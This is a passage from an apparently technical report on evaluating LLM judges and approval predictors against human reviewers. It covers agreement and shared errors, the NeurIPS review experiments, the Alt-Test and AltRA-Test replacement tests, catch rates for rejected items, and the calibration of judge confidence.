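The predictor agrees with the reviewer on 82% + 6% = 88% of changes. It beats human agreement by 6 points while being 4 points less accurate than either human. For any two judges with two possible verdicts,

agreement = 1 − (first error rate) − (second error rate) + 2 × (share of items both get wrong)

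Each additional percentage point of shared error therefore raises agreement by 2 points, even if neither judge becomes more accurate.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) showed how to use agreement between reviewers to find an upper limit on their accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Two reviewers who are both right must agree. So if they are equally accurate, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 82% of the time, the limit is √0.82, or about 90.6%.

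Xu and colleagues use a model's agreement with the human label as a lower bound on its accuracy. If that bound is above the upper bound on human accuracy, allowing for sampling error, they conclude that the model is more accurate than the average annotator. They found several such models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The minimum is valid only if, on items where the human label is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the error. The predictor in the table fails this condition because it is right where the reviewer is wrong on 4% of changes and repeats the reviewer's error on 6%. Its 88% agreement therefore overstates its 86% accuracy. If the errors it shares with one reviewer rose to 8%, their agreement would be 92%, and under this method the predictor would be classed as superhuman despite being less accurate than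 the human reviewers.

Agreement figures can't rule out shared errors. To find them, a team needs evidence that doesn't come from the same reviewers' ordinary verdicts, such as bugs it planted on purpose, later failures, or a much longer examination of some changes.

### Two committees judging the same papers

The examples so far assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. The best-known measurements of disagreement over real approvals suggest that this is optimistic for research papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that decided independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as conference chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and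 colleagues, 2023) reports the larger 2021 repeat. The kappas and the last row of the table below follow from the counts in these two papers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 166 | 882 |
| **Both committees accept** | 22 | 99 |
| **Only one accepts** | 43 | 203 |
| **Neither accepts** | 101 | 580 |
| **Disagreement** | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| **Average agreement of "reject everything" with a committee** | 73.8% | 77.3% |

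In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 count includes as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

Because committees reject most papers, observed agreement has the same weakness here as in the code-review example. In 2021, a rule that rejects every paper would have agreed with a committee slightly more often than the committees agreed with each other. An automated paper reviewer could therefore match the human rate of agreement without being able to recognise any good papers.

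After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. The reviewers gave feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, reviewers called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

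Many of the disputes were close calls. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if we exclude papers where the committees' decisions differed only by the small adjustments they had marked as reasonable. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The experiment itself may have slightly affected the results, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable.

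Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. They split each 2014 score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After they corrected for leniency, personal views accounted for about half of the variance. Those views reflect differences in expertise as well as taste, so the result doesn't mean that half of reviewing is arbitrary, but it makes it hard to define what being "right 90% of the time" would mean for a paper.

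### Agreement among several models

Human labels are expensive, so a team might ask several models for a verdict and treat their agreement as confirmation. This works well if the models make independent errors. With three models that are each right 86% of the time, the majority verdict would be right 94.7% of the time. If the models all make the same errors, they would agree on every item, but the majority would still be right only 86% of the time, no better than one model alone.

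Language-model judges share weaknesses. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three of them on deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Overall, their rank correlations with human consensus scores were 0.86 to 0.92. With prompts that exposed the label, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that did not match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs. Correlations are often lower among items with similar scores, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, comparing the judges with each other would not show how far they were from people on the matching pairs.

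In *M-GATE*, the model judges' scores correlated at 0.83 with each other, compared with about 0.71 for the people, but the judges scored 0.21 points lower than the people on average. Models can also agree less with each other than with people. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Qwen3.5 matched human labels on 80.9% of items, while GPT-5.4 matched Qwen3.5 on only 73.4%.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models may identify tasks that are unsuitable for automation. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison of six models on ten labelling tasks. The models agreed more with each other on the tasks where they also agreed more with people. But a pattern across tasks can't show whether the models share an error on one of them. Baltes and colleagues accept that agreement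 among several judges increases confidence, but they say it doesn't prove that any one judge is valid, and they recommend checking model outputs against human judgment.

### When reviewers want different things

Some disagreement would remain even if every reviewer were careful and well informed. Suppose some of the pipeline's changes collect extra data about users. In a large pool of reviewers, 60% would accept all of these changes and 40% would reject them all on privacy grounds. Two reviewers picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Suppose instead that no one has a settled view, and each reviewer accepts any such change with 60% probability. Two reviewers again agree 52% of the time, so inter-annotator agreement can't distinguish a conflict of values from indecision.

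Asking the same reviewers again can help show whether they disagree because their views differ or because they are undecided. Reviewers with settled views would repeat all their verdicts, while undecided ones would match their own earlier verdicts only 52% of the time. In the tweet study, annotators labelled some tweets twice, and in every dataset but one they agreed with themselves more than with each other. Stable differences between annotators may come from different values or from different interpretations of the instructions, and a team would have to ask for their reasons to find out which.

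A majority label removes the reviewers' disagreement from the data. All 100 changes are labeled "accept", so a predictor that accepts them all gets a perfect score, although 40% of reviewers would call each acceptance a false approval. The score doesn't show how many reviewers objected, or that their objections were all about privacy.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes a long-standing habit of treating disagreement as a fault in the labels, caused by ambiguous tasks or poor annotators. Perspectivist researchers challenge that assumption and want datasets to preserve different people's judgments. This seems right for the privacy example, but a reviewer who misses an incorrect proof has made a mistake, and it would be misleading to preserve that verdict as a legitimate perspective. Keeping each reviewer's verdict and reasons at least lets a team try to distinguish mistakes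 from legitimate differences in judgment. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends analysing the patterns of disagreement and reporting confidence intervals.

Replacing a varied group of reviewers with one predictor can also change who gets approved. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by counting their references could agree perfectly and both be wrong. They argue that where errors are unavoidable, some variation may be good because it can prevent reviewers from always rejecting the same type of paper. Suppose 40% of a field's reviewers would accept an unusual kind of work. A majority of three random reviewers would accept it about 35% of the time. A predictor that reproduced the whole field's majority verdict would reject it every time, and resubmitting it to another conference that used the same predictor wouldn't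 help.

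## Tests of whether a model can take one reviewer's place

The comparisons in the previous section were between a model's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another, but they included no rule for deciding whether the gap was acceptable. Three recent procedures each supply such a rule as a statistical test that the model passes or fails.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for deciding whether a model can take a reviewer's place, because it assumes that the model and the reviewers are equally good and looks for evidence against that. A team that tests a poor model on only 20 changes may well find no significant difference because the sample is too small to show one. A non-inferiority test assumes instead that the model is worse than the reviewers by more than a tolerable amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which the team must set before the test. The model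 passes only if the data make that assumption implausible.

For example, a team might tolerate a loss of up to 5 percentage points of agreement. A small test shows a loss of 2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss, so the model fails. A larger test narrows the range to between no loss and a 4-point loss, so the model passes, although it is probably slightly worse than a reviewer.

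### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test, Alt-Test for short, that compares the model with each reviewer in turn. It works as follows:

1. Set one reviewer aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining reviewers who gave the same verdict as the model, and the share who gave the same verdict as the reviewer set aside.
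2. Count how often the model fits the remaining reviewers at least as well as the reviewer does, and how often the reviewer fits them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract the model's share of items from the reviewer's to get the reviewer's lead. The model beats this reviewer if a t-test shows that the lead is smaller than a margin, ε.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a stricter standard of significance to allow for the number of tests.
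5. Divide the number of reviewers beaten by the total. The model passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues describe ε as a cost-benefit allowance, because a model is cheaper and faster than a person. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for trusted expert reviewers, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

In a simple example, three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model each accept or reject the same 100 code changes. To test whether the model can take Ana's place, she and the model are each compared with Ben and Chloe. When Ana and the model disagree on a change and Ben and Chloe are split, Ana and the model tie, because each matches one of the two. If Ben and Chloe agree, either Ana or the model matches both of them and comes out ahead, and the other is the lone dissenter. Ana's lead is therefore the number of the model's lone dissents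 minus the number of hers, divided by 100.

In this example, the model dissents alone on 6 changes, Ana on 8, Ben on 4 and Chloe on 1. The margin is 0.1.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model fits the others at least as well** | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| **Reviewer fits the others at least as well** | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| **Reviewer's lead** | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| **p-value** | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
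| **Threshold after correction** | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| **Does the model beat this reviewer?** | Yes | Yes | No |

The t-test measures how far each lead falls below the margin, in standard errors. For Chloe the standard error is 0.026, so

*t* = (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.026 ≈ −1.9

A lead this far below the margin would occur about 2.9% of the time if her true lead were exactly 0.1.

That would normally count as significant, but three tests give the model three chances to win by luck. The tests also depend on one another, because each reviewer helps to set the standard for the other two. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for this dependence. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with

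(*i* / *m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

The model wins every comparison up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. On average, at most 5% of the wins will be false. Chloe's p-value is just above its threshold, so the model beats two of the three reviewers. Its winning rate is 0.67, and it passes.

Counting how many reviewers a model beats stops one weak reviewer from deciding the result. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20 and a model scores 70. The model scores above the human average of 60 but beats only one of the three people.

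To choose between models, they recommend a different number, the average share of items on which the model matches the other reviewers at least as well as the reviewer set aside does. In the example this is 0.94. They also prove that a model that always gives the majority verdict gets the highest possible score, 1. The ideal model by this standard therefore always sides with the majority, even where the minority has a good reason to object.

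### Results and the choice of margin

The Alt-Test needs at least three reviewers and at least 30 items for the t-test to be reliable. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough. With a margin of 0.2, most of the best models began to pass before 100 items, while a margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed the test on eight of the ten. When the prompt also included four solved examples, two models passed on a ninth, which contains ratings of machine-written summaries. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations.

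A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it passed. On a task of labelling how two words are related, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label only 39% of the time and still passed. The task had 16 possible labels, and pairs of crowd workers agreed on just 33% of items. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but did not beat any of the three experts, even with a more generous margin. The MT-Bench sample was also smaller, which makes passing harder for any model.

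Results could also differ between parts of one task. On the skin-lesion images, every model passed the test on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. So a team whose reviewers check both style and security should test the two separately.

Whether a model passes depends as much on the margin as on the model. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four of the models. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset. Below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset but one. The recommended values of 0.1 to 0.2 lie between these extremes, where the choice of margin can decide the result.

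In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a margin of 0.2 would let the model dissent alone on 14 changes in 100 and still pass by beating Ana and Ben, who dissent alone on 8 and 4. The rule of thumb prescribes this margin for experts, on the grounds that they are expensive. But an organisation often pays for experts because mistakes in that kind of work have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider, and accept any margin a researcher can justify. For code that goes straight into a product, the justification should probably start from the harm a bad change can do.

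### A rule that accepts everything

The basic Alt-Test has the same weakness as observed agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. Calderon and colleagues noticed this in the summary ratings, where 89% of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. A judge that always answered 5 would tie with the reviewers on at least 89% of items and pass.

The weakness is serious for the running example, in which reviewers accept 900 of 1,000 changes. If three reviewers judge 100 of those changes and always agree, all three reject the same 10. A rule that accepts everything disagrees with them only on those 10 changes, so each reviewer has a lead of 0.10. With 100 changes, that lead is significantly below a margin of 0.2. The rule therefore beats all three reviewers and passes with a winning rate of 1, even though it catches none of the bad changes.

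Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority verdict is. In this example each rejected change counts nine times as much as an accepted one, and each reviewer's lead rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so the rule fails. The correction also makes the test less precise, because 10 changes now carry half the weight. By their formula, the 100 changes give only as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones. Anyone who uses the Alt-Test on an approval predictor should apply this correction unless acceptances and rejections are about equally common.

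### Testing without a fixed group of reviewers

The Alt-Test requires a record of who gave each verdict, and each reviewer must have judged a fair number of the same items as the others. Few organisations have such records, because a change usually goes to whoever is free to review it. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their team includes all three designers of the Alt-Test.

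The other existing test was the Statistical Turing Test, which Jiaman He and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test measures agreement among a panel of people who have all labelled the same items, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It then substitutes the model for each person in turn and checks whether the average alpha of these mixed panels is equivalent to that of the human panel. The equivalence margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a factor for which the original paper recommends no value.

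Because this is a test of equivalence, a model can fail by raising agreement as well as by lowering it. That makes sense for someone who wants a model indistinguishable from a person, for instance to simulate the variety of human opinion. But a team looking for a good reviewer would not want to reject a model for being more consistent than its staff.

Omar and colleagues' own test, AltRA-Test, is a non-inferiority test that doesn't use reviewers' identities. It needs at least three human verdicts on each item, but different people can review different items. A computer draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, as large as the original set. For each sampled item, it picks three human verdicts at random to form a human panel, then replaces one of them, also at random, with the model's verdict to form a mixed panel. It calculates alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels,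 and repeats the process several hundred times.

The margin depends on how much the reviewers disagree. For panels of three it is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − α of the human panels)

If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels' alpha may be as low as 0.56. If the human alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01. Omar and colleagues shrink the margin in proportion for larger panels, because one model among ten reviewers affects alpha less than one among three. The model passes if the mixed panels' alpha plus the margin is higher than the human panels' alpha in at least 95% of the repetitions.

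In effect, the mixed panels may show up to 10% more disagreement than the human ones. Only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so if it approves at the same overall rate as the reviewers, it may disagree with them up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other. If reviewers differ from each other on 10% of changes, a model that differs from each of them on just under 11.5% could pass, given enough data to show that it is within the limit.

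Because alpha corrects for chance, the rule that accepts every change scores poorly on this test. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of changes and have an alpha of 0.60. Replacing one of three verdicts with an automatic acceptance lowers alpha to about 0.27, far below the 0.56 required.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations with known right answers and set error rates for people and models. With 200 items, models that were more reliable than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less reliable models passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more reliable models passed 88% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly passing a worse model, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than the other two tests did, with the Statistical Turing Test made one-sided. These simulations used four possible labels, and the test needs more items when there are only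 two, as in accepting or rejecting a change.

### Results on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then ran AltRA-Test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Some models could not handle every kind of material, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With a default prompt that told the model to reason before answering, the model passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). With the best prompting technique for each pair, the count rose to 95 (47.3%). Because that count takes the best of up to five attempts, luck may account for some of the additional passes. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, produced 83 passes.

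Success depended more on the task than on the model. All the models passed when predicting the star ratings that people gave to restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting technique. Models that passed with all 300 items needed an average of about 115 items to pass.

In 49 of the 71 passes under the default prompt, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it. In another 12, agreement fell but stayed within the margin. In four other cases, the model failed even though agreement held steady or rose, because the results were too uncertain.

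Real datasets seldom include true labels, so researchers usually can't check whether the models that pass a test are accurate. CIFAR-10H, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in 10 categories, is an exception because it has both human labels and the original correct ones. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of a model and a prompting technique. On the images they used, the average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

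This is good evidence that AltRA-Test works when items have a clear answer and people usually find it. The human alpha on these images was 0.88. Reviewers of code or research papers agree much less, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check them against.

### What a pass supports

The Alt-Test and the AltRA-Test both measure what happens when a model replaces one of several reviewers, where the remaining reviewers can still outvote it. The model described earlier dissented alone on 14 changes in 100 and passed with a margin of 0.2. If it replaces Chloe on a panel that decides by majority vote, none of those 14 dissents affects the outcome, because Ana and Ben agree against it, but all 14 become final decisions if it replaces the whole panel. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers whose model has passed can confidently rely on its labels, by which they mean labels that no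 person will check. Passing the test supports that use only if one ordinary reviewer's verdict would have been good enough.

Many teams assign one reviewer to each change, so for them it is right to compare the model with a single person. But replacing all of a team's reviewers with one model is different from replacing one of them, because reviewers miss different types of bugs. If Ana overlooks a type of bug, Ben may catch it when he reviews the next change, whereas a model would miss it every time. The tests compare verdicts item by item and don't penalize repeated errors more than others.

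Whether a model passes also depends on the reviewers in the sample. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a model passes more easily as the human annotators become less reliable, and they warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to get a model through. They ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed, and to use a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low. For a team with one senior engineer whose judgment it trusts, they suggest a version of the test that compares the model with less experienced reviewers by how well each matches the senior engineer. This avoids treating a weak majority as the standard, but weak junior reviewers could still make the model look good.

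When reviewers barely agree, passing AltRA-Test is weak evidence that a model can replace one of them. Replacing one nearly random verdict with another hardly changes alpha, and the test's margin, which grows with disagreement, is at its widest. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1 but sometimes passed below that. The rule that accepts everything would pass, given enough items, if reviewers accepted 90% of changes and their alpha was below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test unless the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets are below this threshold, including one on which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural, where alpha was 0.01. The NeurIPS committees, with a kappa of about 0.34, would meet it.

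A model can pass against a mixed group of reviewers and still fit some of them poorly. Omar and colleagues used safety ratings that 123 people gave to chatbot conversations, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and a model tested on 13 groups has many chances to fail by bad luck. Still, a team whose reviewers have different priorities, such as security and ease of maintenance, could run the same check on each set of reviewers.

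Neither test can reveal errors that the model shares with people, because both use human verdicts as the standard. Omar and colleagues simulated people and models that shared a bias toward the same wrong answers, and worse models still passed less than 5% of the time. But that bias accounted for only some of the errors. If the overlap were stronger, a model could pass despite being less accurate than the reviewers, like the hypothetical predictor in the previous section, which agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other.

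### High agreement with few rejections caught

An approval predictor is largely meant to find work that people would reject, but a model can agree with people very well overall and still miss most of that work. Tang and Qu (2026) found this in a study of grammar tests, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Researchers use these pairs to test language models and usually pay people to check that native speakers share the intended judgment. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do the checking.

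Tang and Qu used 348 pairs of English sentences from the BLiMP collection, each judged by about 20 people. On 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. These pairs are equivalent to changes that reviewers would reject. Three models chose the better sentence in every pair. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three and five judges, scoring both models and panels against the remaining judges.

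| | Agreement with the majority | Share of rejected pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| **One judge** | 86.9% | 47% |
| **Three judges** | 91.9% | 46% |
| **Five judges** | 93.4% | 44% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 95.3% | 9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 94.0% | 20% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 93.7% | 17% |

All three models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but each caught less than half as many rejected pairs as a single human judge. Their agreement was high because they nearly always chose the intended sentence. Always choosing it would have matched the majority on about 94.5% of pairs and caught no rejected ones. The single judge raised many false alarms, since the others rejected only about one in six of the pairs that judge flagged. On a score that combines missed rejections and false alarms, one judge still beat all three models.

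With only 19 rejected pairs, these rates are imprecise. Tang and Qu's criterion, set in advance, was that their best model-based checker should do significantly worse than three judges. The checker did worse, but the difference could have been chance, and they call the result a "weak pass" for their hypothesis. The pattern was also weaker in a larger set of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, of which people rejected 112. The models caught 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs, compared with 50% for one judge, and their combined scores were slightly higher than one judge's.

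Asking the models to rate each sentence separately from 1 to 5 raised the share of English rejections they caught to between 38% and 52%, but it also made them flag many more pairs that people considered fine. Tang and Qu gave the English and French pairs to 10 smaller language models of the kind such tests are meant to assess. Among pairs that people supported, the smaller models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings wrongly flagged than on those the ratings accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the smaller models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random left it unchanged.

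Some of that gap arises because certain pairs are hard for both people and models. Pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder for the smaller models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was larger for every model-based checker that Tang and Qu had planned to test, and in a Dutch replication with the method fixed in advance, the gap for Gemini's ratings was 13.4 points. The checkers seem to go wrong on the same sentences as the models under test. A study of grammar can only suggest that the same holds for code, but if it does, a model that reviews the work of AI agents would be least reliable on the changes the agents got wrong.

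About 100 items are often enough for a replacement test, but in the running example only about 10 of them would be rejections, which is too few to measure a catch rate precisely. A team can add changes that reviewers have already rejected to the test and report the results on them separately.

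## Calibration and the referral of uncertain cases to people

The tests so far count every verdict equally, however confident the predictor was. Many predictors also give a probability, which a team can use to automate only the clear cases. Suppose Predictor B gives 700 of the 1,000 changes a 0.99 probability of approval and the other 300 a probability of 0.69. Reviewers would accept 693 of the 700 and 207 of the 300. If Predictor B had to give a verdict on every change, it would accept them all, and its kappa would be 0. Its probabilities are still useful, because 93 of the 100 changes that reviewers would reject are among the 300.

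### Calibration and its measures

A predictor is calibrated if reviewers approve a share *p* of the items to which it gives an approval probability of *p*. Predictor B is perfectly calibrated, since reviewers approve 693 of the 700 changes it rates at 99% and 207 of the 300 it rates at 69%. Forecasting 90% for every change is also perfectly calibrated, because reviewers approve 90% of the changes, but it gives a team no reason to check one change before another.

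A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. It usually groups items into bins by predicted probability and plots the share of each bin that reviewers approved against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. If Predictor B had given the 300 changes a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.69, their point would be well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

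Expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |share approved − average prediction|

For the overconfident version of Predictor B, this is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Lower is better. For the constant forecast it is

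0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

| | Constant 90% | Predictor B | Overconfident version of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |
| **Brier score** | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| **Chance of scoring an approved change above a rejected one (ties count half)** | 50% | 85% | 85% |

The constant forecast has a lower expected calibration error than the overconfident predictor, but the overconfident predictor has the better Brier score because that score also measures how well a predictor separates good changes from bad ones. Partly for this reason, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat expected calibration error as a secondary measure in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Expected calibration error also depends on the width of the bins, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin.

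### When reviewers split

If reviewers disagree about an item, a predictor can predict either the share who approve or the majority verdict. In the earlier privacy example, where 60% of reviewers would accept each change, a forecast of 60% looks badly underconfident when compared with the majority labels, while 100% looks perfect. But the right forecast is 60% if one randomly chosen reviewer decides each change, and about 65% if three random reviewers vote.

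In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that measuring calibration to the majority label is problematic in theory when people inherently disagree. They propose measures that compare the prediction for each item with the distribution of human judgments on it. Comparing item by item also reveals errors that calibration can miss. Suppose every reviewer accepts the same 60 of 100 changes and rejects the other 40. A predictor that forecasts 60% approval for every change would be calibrated, but wrong about each one, because reviewers were unanimous on all of them.

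Models tend to perform worse on items that people disagree about. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), five annotators rated the severity of cyberbullying in each of 9,553 comments. The model's error rate was 1.9 times higher on comments where fewer than four of the five agreed. In examples where the annotators split, a baseline model put most of its probability on one severity level even after recalibration, while a model trained on the full distribution of labels followed the split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human preference scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.43 on all 500 items and 0.25 on the 60% with the most disagreement.

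### Errors that cancel out across kinds of item

Calibration is an average over all items with the same score, so a predictor can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about one kind of item. Suppose 50 of Predictor B's 700 confident changes alter database tables. Reviewers would reject 5 of those 50 but only 2 of the other 650. The true approval rates are 90% and 99.7%, yet Predictor B gives all 700 changes a score of 0.99 and remains perfectly calibrated overall. The team would find the problem only by checking database changes separately.

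Difficulty often produces this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Writing style can also produce it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without text, on pairs of answers. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborately written, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written.

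### Getting a probability from a judge

The simplest way to get a probability from a language-model judge is to ask for one in the prompt, which gives its stated confidence. If the team has access to the model's raw scores for possible next words, it can use token probabilities instead. With scores *a* for "accept" and *r* for "reject", the probability of approval is

P(accept) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*r*)

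Repeated sampling means asking the judge model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting the verdicts, so eight acceptances out of ten give a confidence of 80% in acceptance. A probe is a small linear model that estimates the chance that a verdict is right from the judge's internal activations. It requires access to those activations and a training set of verdicts already marked right or wrong.

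These methods can give very different results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares three of the methods. The table gives the expected calibration errors for its Llama 70B judge.

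| | Human preferences | JudgeBench (hard, objective answers) | RewardBench (easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence** | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| **Majority of ten samples** | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| **Probe** | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe did best on the first two and worst on RewardBench, where judges are right so often that overconfidence does little harm. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. For Qwen 32B on human preferences, drawing ten samples gave an error of 0.065, slightly better than the probe's 0.077, but took about ten times as much computation.

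Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) favours stated probabilities, based on 490 pairs of answers. In the highest bin, the stated probability that the first answer would win averaged 0.88, and that answer won 76% of the time. Token probabilities in the highest bin averaged 0.98, but the first answer won only 61% of the time. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better method can change with how the comparison is made, even for the same answers. A team therefore has to test the method it plans to use on its own reviewers' decisions.

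### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the stated confidence of 14 models on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, with an expected calibration error of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4%, with a calibration error of 12 points.

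Newer models do much better on the same pairs. Li, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of them, and that only 2.0% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Those confident mistakes still made up a quarter of its errors, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the share was 68%.

Judges can also be confident about tasks they can barely do. On 200 general answers that people had labelled for made-up claims, with no reference text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, although their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. Good results on JudgeBench are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do on work that has no reference answer, which includes much of what human reviewers approve.

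Models can also be overconfident when predicting human preferences. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of annotators on 72.4% of chat comparisons, with an expected calibration error of about 0.22 for both stated confidence and token probabilities. They reduced the error to 0.095 with Simulated Annotators, which shows the model examples of five annotators' past preferences in turn and averages the resulting probabilities. Much of the gain seems to come from averaging over several prompts, since even examples with random labels lowered the error to 0.113.

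*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, although two beat the human tester.

A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with how accurate its predictions are. In an experiment in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the description revealed only that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

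### What recalibration achieves

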